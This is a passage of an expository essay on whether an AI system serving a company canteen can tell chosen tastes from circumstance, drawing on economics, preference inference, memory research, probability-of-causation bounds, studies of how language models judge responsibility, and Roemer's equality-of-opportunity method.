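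In Stigler and Becker's model, the listener's preference for musical appreciation never changes. People produce appreciation by combining listening time with "music capital", the training and experience that help them get something out of music. Past listening adds to this capital, so each new hour yields more appreciation. Because each unit of appreciation then takes less listening time, people consume more of it, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls.

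An observer can't tell from a person's choices whether their taste changed or they gained a skill. Suppose the pleasure of an elaborate meal is the importance a person gives to fine food multiplied by how much they can appreciate in it, while an ordinary meal always gives 1.5. At first, importance and appreciation are both 1, so the elaborate meal gives 1 and the person eats the ordinary one. They then take a tasting course. A change in taste would raise importance to 2, while a new skill would raise appreciation to 2 instead. Either way, the elaborate meal now gives 2, so the person chooses it.

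Joel also gets less from ordinary food than he used to, and explaining this takes one more step. Stigler and Becker describe a second kind of capital, which consumption uses up. In their example, taking heroin now makes it harder to produce euphoria later. We could likewise suppose that fine dining reduces Joel's ability to enjoy plain soup, and his taste would still count as unchanged.

They did not think evidence could prove their assumption directly, but they recommended it because they expected it to explain more than the alternative. That is a reasonable way to choose an economic model, but a poor basis for deciding how much someone's complaint should count. A filter that penalised people for "changing their tastes" would penalise Joel under one description but not the other, although he took the same courses and eats the same meals. It would be better to ask what he did and what he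 expected to result, since those facts are the same under either description.

### Inferring what people want in the first place

The system has to reason from preferences back to their history, but it doesn't observe the preferences either. It has to infer them from behaviour, a task AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The goal is to find a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain what a person does.

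Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell originally dealt with this in 2000 by choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. This picks a single answer, but the margin comes from the researcher, not from the data.

The problem gets worse if people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann treated behaviour as the product of a reward and a method of pursuing it. A diner who always leaves the soup may dislike soup and act sensibly. Or he may love soup and always do the opposite of what he wants, or have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations fit his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a general preference for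 simple explanations does not solve this, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. An observer also needs assumptions about how people go wrong, which can't come from the behaviour alone.

Later research has mostly examined what an observer can do without a unique answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. Different models can fit the same past behaviour but lead to different actions in new conditions, so the paper works out which actions remain possible. In the canteen, a diner may avoid the soup because she dislikes it or because she wrongly believes that it contains milk, and a label saying it is milk-free would change her behaviour only in the second case.

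*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a game in which an observer tries to learn one player's reward. If both players use fixed strategies, the exact reward can be impossible to recover. The paper therefore aims for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one, but shows that even this can be impossible when play is fixed. An observer can learn more by watching someone in several environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that what the observer learns this way is guaranteed to carry over to new environments, even if the reward is still not fully known.

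Two rewards that lead to the same actions in every situation are equally useful to a planner designed only to serve good lunches. But a responsibility filter may need to distinguish between two histories that lead to the same actions in every situation, because they may call for different weights. Changing the menu more often would give the system more evidence of what Joel likes, but would not show how he came to like it.

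### What people honestly remember

The obvious alternative is to ask Joel. He might lie if he knew his answer affected his influence over the menu, but suppose for now that he wants to answer accurately.

Choice blindness experiments suggest that people can misjudge even their very recent preferences. In these experiments, researchers secretly switch a participant's answer and see whether the participant objects. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A slip of paper glued to the questionnaire then came away and reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals when they read their answers aloud, or 47% including those they said afterwards had seemed wrong. Even on the second count, 69% of participants missed at least one. Participants were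 more likely to notice when their opinions were strong, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) tried the method on the kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, and they failed to report 91% of these swaps.

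People can notice a swap without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pairs they had swapped, the share identified either then or earlier rose to 92%. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

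These newer results make it doubtful that people are as blind to their own choices as the early studies suggested. They are less reassuring for a system that relies on what people tell it because, as Wu points out, someone who notices a false record and lets it stand supplies the same wrong data as someone who never noticed.

A false record can also change what people think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people on a Swedish campus mark their views on a 100-point scale, then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side. Participants let about half of the changes stand. A week later, 41% of their answers on those issues were on the opposite side from their original view, compared with 12% for answers the researchers had left alone.

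That comparison probably overstates the effect, because people who were unsure to begin with were more likely to accept a change. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the researchers decided at random which to alter. The difference was about 13 points after a few minutes and a modest 4 to 5 points after a week. When people accepted a change, their views moved about ten points further in the short term if they had also had to give reasons for the false answer. A canteen that showed Joel a mistaken profile and asked him to explain it might therefore alter the memory it was trying to collect.

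All these experiments concern answers given minutes earlier, whereas Joel would have to remember how he felt about food years ago. Long-running surveys are a better test, because researchers can compare what people remember with what they said at the time.

CIDRAP's *Partial recall* describes such a comparison for the COVID-19 pandemic. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people both misremembered their answers from 2020 or 2021, but in opposite ways. In *Learning from the past?*, the researchers, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), attribute this to continuing polarisation between the two groups. People seem to remember their past in a way that suits the side they are on now. If something similar happens with food, a committed gourmet may sincerely remember always having cared about it, and the canteen would wrongly conclude that he never chose his taste.

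Memories of satisfaction can mislead in the other direction. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) analysed four surveys from the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which asked more than 60,000 adults about their current and past life satisfaction. The German data covered 11,056 people who rated their satisfaction every year between 2006 and 2016 (Association for Psychological Science, *Was I Happy Then?*). On average, people remembered being less happy than they had said they were, and so overstated how much their lives had improved. Unhappy people instead overstated how much their lives had got worse.

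This second pattern is a problem for a responsibility filter, because the filter is applied only to dissatisfied people. Someone like Ines, who has never enjoyed food much, may honestly recall a time when she did. To the canteen, she would then appear to have acquired a taste she once lacked, which is part of the evidence that a taste was chosen. The bias may be weaker for lunch than for life satisfaction, which is much broader, but we can't assume that honest errors cancel out.

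Errors in memory can be large. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compares what women said about their health at the start of a trial with what they later remembered. On seven of ten scales, they remembered their health as significantly worse than they had first reported. Their average score for being able to work and carry out daily activities was 72 out of 100 when first reported and 41 when recalled later.

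Memory still carries some information. *Well-being Changes from Year to Year*, which also uses the German survey, finds that people's current satisfaction strongly influences what they remember, but that their memories are also significantly related to the answers they actually gave in the past. When two people have identical tastes, their recollections are therefore better evidence of how they acquired those tastes than their present choices are, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that 80% of people who trained their palates remember once enjoying ordinary food, and so do 50% of people who never enjoyed it. If the chance that a diner trained his palate was initially 25%, hearing him say that he used to enjoy canteen lunches should raise it to only about 35%.

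### When a lower number does not mean less satisfaction

*Well-being Changes from Year to Year* reports that, on average, people remembered their satisfaction rising, while their yearly answers showed it falling. Faulty recall could explain the difference, but so could a change in the standards people use to rate their lives. A woman whose life has improved may give it the same 7 out of 10 as last year because she now expects more.

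Differences between people cause the same problem. Suppose one diner uses the full range from 0 to 1, while another thinks anything above 0.5 is excessive and halves every rating. The second diner feels 0.4 and reports 0.2. She is reporting honestly, since nobody told her what the numbers mean, but a power mean with p = −1 gives her four times the marginal weight that her real satisfaction would.

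A change in standards can look like cultivated dissatisfaction. Suppose people rate a meal by dividing their enjoyment of it by their enjoyment of the best meal they can imagine. Before his training, Joel gets 3 units of enjoyment from the soup, and the best meal he can imagine would give him 5, so he rates the soup 0.6. On the tasting holidays he then discovers meals that give him 15. He still gets 3 units from the soup, but he now rates it 0.2. The drop follows his own deliberate actions, but he enjoys the soup exactly as much as before, so a filter would be searching for the origin of a dissatisfaction that does not exist.

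Trade-offs may help here, as they did with Karim. If Joel would still walk just as far for the soup as he did before the holidays, his enjoyment probably hasn't fallen much, unless walking has become easier for him. His old ratings are less useful than they seem, because the same number can stand for different amounts of enjoyment in different years. Regular surveys add another problem because people may remember their answers from the previous round, as some members of a German panel did in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023). A diner who remembers writing 0.6 last time may write it again to be consistent, hiding a real change.

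Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same few items and use the ratings to align their scales. In the canteen, this might mean giving all four diners a spoonful of the same soup. The method assumes that everyone experiences the soup the same way, so any difference in the ratings comes from how they use the scale. That assumption fails for Joel and Ines, because a trained palate and a digestive disorder both change what the soup is like to eat.

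## Judging what one person would have felt had things been different

Suppose the canteen has solved the problems of memory and rating scales, and knows that Joel trained his palate and really gets only 0.2 from the soup. It still doesn't know whether the training is why he dislikes it, because some people who never took a tasting course dislike canteen soup too. Experiments can show how training affects diners on average, but usually not how it affected Joel.

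Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, separate questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. In their example, before a woman called Ann takes a drug, we can ask how it would change her chance of dying, and we can answer that with a good trial. If she has taken the drug and died, a court may ask whether she would have lived without it. The answer depends on what would have happened if she had not taken it, which nobody can observe.

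Statisticians write this down by giving each person two potential outcomes. For a diner, Y(1) is how they would feel after training their palate and Y(0) is how they would feel without training, with 1 for dissatisfied and 0 for satisfied. X is 1 if they did train. Both outcomes belong to the same diner, but we only ever see one of them. The probability of causation is

PC = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y(1) = 1)

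In words, it is the probability that someone who trained and became dissatisfied would have been satisfied without the training.

### What a trial can establish about Joel

Now turn Ann's drug into palate training. In a hypothetical trial, a lottery sends 100 diners on a tasting course and keeps another 100 off it. A year later, 30 of the trained diners are dissatisfied with the canteen, compared with 12 of the untrained ones. The difference is 18 percentage points. (Dawid and colleagues write 28 by mistake, while Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2016), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, give the right figure for the same table.)

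A diner can respond to training in four ways, and the trial doesn't show how many diners respond in each way. Here are two populations of 100 diners that would both produce the trial's results.

| How diners respond | Training never prevents dissatisfaction | Training prevents as much as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with or without training | 12 | 0 |
| Dissatisfied only with training | 18 | 30 |
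| Dissatisfied only without training | 0 | 12 |
| Satisfied with or without training | 70 | 58 |
| Total dissatisfied if everyone trains | 30 | 30 |
| Total dissatisfied if nobody trains | 12 | 12 |
| Probability of causation | 18/30 = 0.60 | 30/30 = 1 |

PC cannot be lower than 0.60. Let p₁ be the share of people who are dissatisfied with training and p₀ the share who are dissatisfied without it. The people who would be dissatisfied either way are all included in p₀, so their share is at most p₀. At least p₁ − p₀ must therefore be dissatisfied only because of the training. Dividing by p₁, the share of trained people who are dissatisfied, gives

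PC ≥ (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the risk ratio, p₁/p₀. In the trial it is 30/12, or 2.5, so PC is at least 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.60. The upper bound is 1, which tells us nothing.

Dawid and colleagues give figures showing how a hidden trait could raise PC to 1. Suppose half of all diners have a keen sense of smell. Training makes 60% of them dissatisfied, and none of them would be dissatisfied without it. In the other half, 24% are dissatisfied without training and nobody is dissatisfied with it. Overall, 30 in 100 diners are again dissatisfied with training and 12 in 100 without it, but now every trained diner who is dissatisfied is so because of the training. We wouldn't need to test Joel's sense of smell, because only people with a keen one could have ended up dissatisfied after training, as he did.

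Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) shows that PC equals exactly 1 − 1/RR if nothing influences both who trains and who ends up dissatisfied, and if training never makes anyone satisfied who would otherwise have been dissatisfied. The lottery ensures the first condition within the trial. The second is hard to believe about food, since a good course might teach some people to enjoy plain dishes they used to find dull.

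Courts often treat a risk ratio above 2 as enough to hold someone legally responsible, because the probability of causation (PC) is then above 0.5, meaning causation is more likely than not. But a risk ratio of 2 or less doesn't show that PC is 0.5 or less. If 30% of people were dissatisfied with training and 30% without it, the risk ratio would be 1, but PC could still be anything from 0 to 1. Training might have no effect on anyone, or out of every 100 people it might make 30 dissatisfied with lunch and prevent dissatisfaction in 30 others.

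### People who decided for themselves

The figure of 0.60 applies to Joel only if he resembles the people in the trial and if his reasons for training had nothing to do with how it would affect him. The lottery guaranteed the second condition for the participants, but Joel chose to sign up for his course. If people who sign up respond differently from people who don't, the trial data alone are not enough to bound his PC.

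A survey of diners who made their own decisions can help. Dawid and colleagues give a second table for Ann's drug. If its figures are applied to the canteen, 18 of 100 people who chose to train are dissatisfied, compared with 24 of 100 who chose not to. On these figures alone, training seems to protect slightly against dissatisfaction. Combined with the trial, they show that training caused the dissatisfaction of all 18.

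To see why, imagine that none of these 200 people had trained. According to the trial, 12% of them, or 24 people, would be dissatisfied. But there are already 24 dissatisfied people among those who chose not to train. That leaves nobody among the 100 who did train who would have been dissatisfied anyway. Tian and Pearl's general formula gives the same answer:

PC ≥ [Q(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / Q(X = 1, Y = 1) = (0.21 − 0.12)/0.09 = 1

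Here Q refers to the survey. It finds 21% of all 200 people dissatisfied, and 9% both trained and dissatisfied.

A small change in the counts would remove this certainty. If 20 of the untrained people were dissatisfied instead of 24, four of the trained ones might have been dissatisfied anyway, and the lower bound would fall to 14/18, or about 0.78. Dawid and colleagues treat their proportions as exact, but chance could easily produce a difference of four in a survey of this size. The calculation is also valid only if the survey and the trial describe the same kind of people.

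### Evidence about how the training works

Knowing how training produces dissatisfaction can lower the upper bound, which nothing so far has done. Suppose training works only by giving people a habit of comparing every dish with a better one, which statisticians would call a mediator. With Dawid and colleagues' figures, 25% of trained diners have the habit, compared with 2.5% of untrained ones. Of those with the habit, 90% are dissatisfied, compared with 10% of those without it. These numbers reproduce the trial's results, in which 30% of trained diners and 12% of untrained ones were dissatisfied.

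Of 100 trained diners, an average of 22.5 have the habit and are dissatisfied, and 7.5 are dissatisfied without having it. Training can have caused almost none of those 7.5 cases, because it affects satisfaction only through the habit. The exceptions are people who lost the habit through training and would have been satisfied if they had kept it, at most 0.25 per 100. Training therefore caused at most 22.75 of the 30 cases of dissatisfaction, and PC lies between 0.60 and 0.76. This assumes that no other factor affects both the habit and the dissatisfaction.

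That range applies to a diner whose habits we don't know. Checking whether Joel has the habit would help much more. Under the same assumptions, PC is at least 0.80 if he has it and at most about 0.03 if he doesn't.

Training may also reduce Joel's enjoyment of lunch in other ways, for instance by giving him new friends who eat elsewhere. Murtas and colleagues show that when there are several routes, knowing about one mediator may or may not lower the upper bound. In one of their examples, it lowers the bound from 1 to 0.81. In another, the bound is 0.95 with the mediator and 0.88 without it. Both bounds are valid, so an analyst can calculate both and use the lower one.

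Facts about the person can change the range a lot. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, imagine a vaccine trial in a population with two equally common ancestries. They calculate the probability that a person would survive with the vaccine and die without it. This probability is between 0.10 and 0.50 for a random member of the population, between 0.55 and 0.75 for someone known to have one of the ancestries, and between 0 and 0.25 for someone with the other. A canteen that relied on a correct figure for diners in general could therefore still be wrong about Joel, and one more entry on his health form might reverse its judgement.

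### When satisfaction is a matter of degree

Sorting diners into satisfied and dissatisfied also hides how far training lowered Joel's score, and a filter would need that amount to correct for the loss. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, use two thresholds instead of one. In the canteen, we could take a trained diner who scores 0.2 or lower and ask how likely it is that they would have scored above 0.5 without training.

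Suppose that 30% of trained diners score 0.2 or lower, while 12% of untrained diners score 0.2 or lower and 24% score 0.5 or lower. The probability that a trained diner who scored 0.2 or lower, such as Joel, would have scored above 0.5 without training is then between 1 − 0.24/0.30, or 0.20, and 1. If we assume that training never raises anyone's score, the upper bound falls to 0.60. The same assumption would fix the probability at exactly 0.60 if we asked only whether he would have scored above 0.2. It leaves a range for 0.5 because it settles the direction of the effect but not its size, so Joel might have scored 0.25 or 0.9 without training.

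To narrow the range further, Chaoge and colleagues make assumptions about how the two potential outcomes are related. For example, someone who is easy to please before training is probably easier to please than most people after it. They apply this idea to data on 4,642 births in Pennsylvania. For babies who weighed at least 3,000 grams and whose mothers did not smoke, they estimate the probability that the baby would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if the mother had smoked. The average probability is between 6.3% and 14.3% without an assumption about how the two potential weights are related, and between 6.3% and 9.7% if they are not negatively related.

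No data can confirm the assumed relationship, because we never observe both outcomes for the same person. Assuming too much can also produce a range that is precise but wrong. Chaoge and colleagues ran a check on nine simulated populations whose true averages they knew. In all nine, the range based on their narrowest assumption, which was meant to represent expert knowledge, lay entirely above the true value.

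### What a high probability leaves open

Even if the canteen somehow established that Joel's PC is 0.95, it would still not know whether he chose his dissatisfaction. In the hypothetical trial, a lottery decided who took the course, so none of the trained diners chose to train, yet PC is at least 0.60 for those who became dissatisfied. PC could be just as high for someone whose employer sent him on the course.

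A high PC also doesn't show that Joel could have foreseen the result, which is part of the stricter meaning of "chosen". PC is calculated on the assumption that the bad outcome has happened, but a person has to decide whether to train before knowing the outcome. In the trial, 70 of the 100 trained diners stayed satisfied, so someone who read the results before enrolling could reasonably have expected to stay satisfied too. If 1 in 1,000 trained people became dissatisfied, compared with 1 in 10,000 untrained people, PC would be at least 0.90, even though hardly anyone would have planned for that outcome.

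PC also doesn't measure a share of responsibility. The diner who came to love fish before the canteen's supplier closed would be satisfied today if he had never acquired the taste, or if the supplier were still in business. PC is 1 for each of these causes, so the figures add up to 2. A low PC doesn't show that someone isn't responsible. If Joel would have picked up the same taste from his brother a month later, PC for the tasting course is close to 0, even though he took the course freely and knew how it would affect him.

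We can also imagine Joel without his training in more than one way. The canteen's planner responds to ratings, so if Joel had never trained, both his ratings and the menu would have been different. If we hold today's menu fixed, he might have scored it 0.6. But perhaps his complaints got rid of a dreadful stew, and without them he would now be eating it and scoring 0.3. Under Tian and Pearl's definition, we take a model of how things affect one another, set training to "no", and work out what follows. Whether the stew comes back depends on whether the model includes the planner's response. It seems sensible to hold the menu fixed when comparing Joel's claim on today's menu with Ines's, but to work out how much worse off his choice left him overall, we would have to let the menu change.

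An egalitarian may also want to ask whether Joel would have trained at all if he had grown up in different circumstances. This question is about his choice, whereas PC is about the choice's effect, and it is at least as hard to answer.

### How people judge when the counterfactual is missing

In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) examined how people handle this last kind of question in a series of experiments with about 9,000 US respondents. Workers found email addresses online, and a lottery determined whether they earned $0.50 or $0.10 per completed task. They completed 16.8 tasks on average at the higher rate and 5.0 at the lower one. Other participants, called spectators, saw how much two workers with different rates had done and could redistribute their combined earnings.

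In the main experiment, about half of the 653 spectators judged pairs of workers who learned their pay rates only after finishing, so the rates could not have affected how hard they worked. The rest judged pairs who knew their rates from the start, so the low rate had discouraged one worker and the high rate had encouraged the other. Both groups judged the same combinations of completed tasks. A spectator who allowed for the discouragement would have given more to the low-paid worker when the workers had known their rates from the start.

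Spectators did compensate for the low rate itself. They raised the low-paid worker's average share of the money from 31.9% to 44.1% when the workers had not known their rates. But his share was 43.6% when the workers had known, so he got nothing extra for having been discouraged. The margin of error rules out compensation for discouragement of more than 0.8 percentage points.

Spectators understood that pay affects effort. They estimated that workers did about 3.5 times as much work at the higher rate, and the true figure was 3.3. Andre also explained the effect to them just before they divided the money, but this made no difference.

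Information about the particular worker did matter. In a later experiment, Andre asked workers to commit to a number of tasks at each rate before the lottery decided which rate applied. This showed how much the same person would work at either rate, which is normally impossible to observe. When spectators learned that the low-paid worker would have matched his partner at the higher rate, they gave him 9.7 percentage points more than when they learned that he would have done no extra work. When they learned neither, they treated him much as if he would have done no extra work, which Andre calls a "burden of the doubt".

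Many spectators would not have made allowance in any case. From decisions made with the counterfactual known, Andre estimated how common different views of fairness were:

| What the spectator thinks is fair | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Pay people for the work they actually did | 40% |
| Pay people for the work they would have done in equal circumstances | 28% |
| Leave the original earnings alone | 16% |
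| Split the money equally | 15% |

The proportions depend on the setting. More spectators rewarded workers for what they would have done on equal terms when the unequal rates had come about unfairly, for example because one worker selfishly took the better rate.

Andre found a similar pattern in stories closer to ordinary life. In one, a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion because his racist boss has never promoted anyone who isn't white. Respondents gave him an average of 14% of the bonus that came with the promotion. They gave him 13.6 percentage points more if they knew he would have worked hard under a fair boss. For a man who grew up poor and never worked hard, the same kind of information added only 4 points.

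These experiments describe how people judge but don't show that they judge well, which is a reason for caution about training a responsibility filter on ordinary people's verdicts. Such a filter would probably hold a diner fully responsible for a taste that his job had pushed him into, unless he could prove he would have avoided it in another job. Few diners could prove that, and the canteen can't go back and ask Joel to commit himself in advance. The economist John Roemer compares a person's effort with that of other people in the same circumstances, which avoids guessing what the person would have chosen in different ones.

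### How language models judge responsibility

A designer might prefer to give each diner's story to a language model and ask how responsible the diner is. Recent tests suggest the answer would depend heavily on how the designer asked the question.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations on stories that earlier researchers had given to people. In the stories, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. On a five-point scale of how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 and people 4.42. But about 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while models using extended reasoning did so 9% of the time and other models 25%. Most configurations nearly always left the choice to chance. The models also rated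 deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did.

The influence Joel kept under a filter built on such a model could therefore depend on how the filter used the model. He might lose most of his influence if the model rated his responsibility and the filter converted that rating into a weight, but none if the model set the weights directly. The models may be more likely to penalise people when less is at stake than a kidney. In a version about hip replacements, where smoking complicates recovery, one model that had always chosen at random between the kidney patients favoured the non-smoker 85% of the time.

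Foresight also affected the models' ratings more than people's. People's ratings hardly changed with what the patient could have known about the risk. The models' ratings fell sharply if the patient had no access to the information, and were similarly low if someone had wrongly assured the patient that the habit was safe. But they differed little between a patient who knew the risk and one who could easily have found out. On this point, the models' ratings were closer than people's to the philosophers' condition that a person expected, or should have expected, the bad consequences of a choice.

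Models match human judgement less well across a wider range of stories. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to rate people's responsibility or blame as none, low, medium or high. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same rating as human experts 58% of the time. Yu and colleagues had kept only the questions on which two psychologists independently agreed, so the models would probably do worse on disputed cases like Joel's.

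They also altered the internal signals that corresponded to particular features of a story in five small models. Strengthening the signal for intention or for a duty to prevent harm raised the models' ratings of responsibility fairly consistently, as psychological theories of blame predict. The signal for whether the person could have prevented the outcome had the least consistent effect. A responsibility filter depends on that feature, because it has to distinguish Joel from Ines, who could do nothing about her disorder. Larger models may handle it better.

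A model's size can also affect the verdict by changing which causes it favours. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and reports that the smaller ones relied more on luck and the difficulty of the task to explain how people had done, especially when they had failed. Larger models relied more on causes within the person. If the same trend held for food, replacing the canteen's model with a larger one might lead to a harsher verdict on Joel even though nothing about him had changed.

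In the kidney stories, the researchers stated what the patient had done and what he could have known. The canteen would have to find out the same things about Joel before it could write his story.

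## Separating choice from circumstance in population data

Roemer's method compares people who had the same circumstances and attributes the remaining differences between them to their own actions. Economists have used it since the 1990s to estimate how much of a country's inequality is unfair. An AI system with enough users could apply it to satisfaction scores.

### Comparing people with their own group

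Roemer (2024) sets out the steps in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*. The researcher first chooses an outcome, such as income or life expectancy, and then lists circumstances, which are things that affect the outcome but that people can't control. People with nearly the same circumstances form a circumstance group, which Roemer calls a "type". In his example the circumstances are sex, race, a rural or urban upbringing, IQ and family income. The first three take two values each and the other two take four each, which gives 2³ × 4² = 128 groups. In a population of about a million, the average group has about 8,000 members, enough to show how the outcome varies within it.

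The next step is to measure effort. Roemer assumes that, luck aside, people who try harder do better than others in their group. A person's centile in the group's outcomes is then their centile for effort, so nobody has to observe effort directly.

Roemer gives the example of Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Each is at the 60th centile of incomes in their own group, so Roemer counts their effort as equal, even if Jack spent many more hours studying.

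His reason is that a group's distribution of effort is itself a circumstance. If Jill's background makes studying harder, most people in her group will study less, and no single member is responsible for that. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) gives an example in which effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged group and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person who puts in 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged group but only at the 25th percentile of the advantaged one. Roemer would say that this person is trying very hard if they belong to the disadvantaged group, but not if they belong to the advantaged one. He adds that this judgement makes sense only with a causal theory of why the circumstances made effort harder.

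The aim is a policy that brings the groups' outcomes close together at a high level. Write v_t(π) for the outcome at centile π of group t. Roemer's usual rule takes the worst-off group at each centile, averages over all centiles, and picks the policy with the highest result:

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π) dπ

Suppose the company has equal numbers of employees with and without a recorded food allergy and is choosing between three canteen menus. For simplicity, everyone in the same third of a group has the same score.

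| Menu | Scores without an allergy (bottom, middle and top third) | Scores with an allergy (bottom, middle and top third) | Average of all scores | Roemer's rule | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.50 | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| C | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.33 | **0.30** |

Averaging selects menu A, maximin selects menu C, and Roemer's rule selects menu B. Under menu B, scores for people with allergies still range from 0.2 to 0.6. Roemer's rule allows this spread because it treats differences within a group as the result of effort.

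For satisfaction scores, "effort" has to mean the choices that make people easier to satisfy, such as trying unfamiliar dishes or not cultivating expensive tastes. A responsibility filter could then treat a low centile as a sign that someone's dissatisfaction was chosen.

### Twenty people in pain

Suppose 100 employees have the same recorded background. Twenty of them have unrecorded chronic pain, which leads them to report the 20 lowest scores. The method puts all 100 in one group, so these 20 fill the bottom 20 centiles and count as having made the least effort. A filter based on centiles would reduce the weight given to them first, although they did not choose their pain.

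Now suppose the company starts recording pain, which splits the 100 into 20 people with pain and 80 without. A woman with pain who ranked 15th from the bottom of the 100 is also 15th from the bottom of the 20, so she moves from the 15th centile to the 75th. A colleague without pain who ranked 30th from the bottom of the 100 is now 10th from the bottom of the 80, so he drops from the 30th centile to about the 13th. Their apparent effort has changed even though neither of them has done anything differently.

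The missing entry also distorts the overall result. Researchers usually measure inequality of opportunity as the share of inequality that would remain if everyone had the average outcome of their group. If pain isn't recorded and everyone is in one group, that share is zero. Suppose that people with pain average 0.2 and the others average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 inside each group. With the population split 20/80 between the groups, the variance between them is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.0256, and the variance within them is 0.1² = 0.01. Recording pain raises the measured share from zero to 0.0256/0.0356, or 72%.

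With unlimited data, adding a circumstance to the list can raise but not lower the share of variation explained by circumstances. An estimate from an incomplete list is therefore a lower bound on that share, and the share the researcher attributes to effort is an upper bound.

### How much the missing circumstances matter

The lower bound on the share of inequality due to circumstances can be very low. In *Economic Development As Opportunity Equalization*, Roemer (2013) grouped male workers in Sweden by their parents' education alone and attributed 1.5% of their income inequality to circumstances. An earlier Swedish study that he co-wrote used more than 1,100 groups and put the share at 25% or more. For Brazil, he calculated 1.6% from race, rural or urban upbringing and the sex of the head of household. Other researchers found about 32% using a list that included parents' education and region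 of birth. The methods also differed within each pair of studies, so the longer lists of circumstances may not explain the whole gap. Anyone who treated the 1.5% as the full effect of circumstances would hold Swedish men responsible for nearly all the income inequality between them.

In *Bounds of Unfair Inequality of Opportunity*, Niehues and Peichl (2012) looked for an upper bound on the earnings inequality that circumstances could explain. They used surveys that had followed the same people for many years to estimate a permanent component of each person's earnings, much as Heckman gave each person a separate baseline. This component contains the effect of every fixed circumstance, recorded or not, and of any effort that never varies, such as lifelong diligence. Counting all of it as circumstance gives the upper bound.

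For annual earnings, the lower bound was 16% in the United States and 28% in Germany, and the upper bounds were 33–36% and 47–62%, respectively. For long-run earnings in the United States, the lower bound rose to 30% and the upper bound to 70–75%, leaving a gap of 40–45 percentage points.

Each upper bound is a range because circumstances also affect effort. Suppose that growing up with little variety in food lowers a person's satisfaction with the canteen by 0.1 directly. It also leads them to try two fewer new dishes, each of which would have added 0.05. The total loss is 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2. Roemer would count all of it as circumstance. Someone who holds people responsible for their effort, whatever shaped it, would count only the direct 0.1. Niehues and Peichl calculated the bound both ways. The difference was up to 15 percentage points in Germany but only 3 in the United States, so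 the German bound depends much more on this moral decision, which can't be made from the earnings data. Sex affected their results considerably, mainly by influencing who worked and who worked part-time.

Neither bound would separate Ines from Joel. If Ines's disorder is unrecorded, the lower bound counts both low scores as effort. If Joel trained his palate before the survey began, both low scores belong to the permanent component, which the upper bound counts as circumstance. The upper bound also assumes that circumstances don't change, so it could leave out the effect of pain that began halfway through the survey.

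More data and better statistics help with a different problem, which is that a finite sample can make the estimated effect of circumstances too high even when the list of circumstances is incomplete. Ten circumstances with three values each would give 59,049 possible groups, as Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023) point out in *The roots of inequality*. Many of these groups would contain only a few people, and chance differences between them would look like effects of circumstance. If everyone were in a group of their own, circumstances would appear to explain everything.

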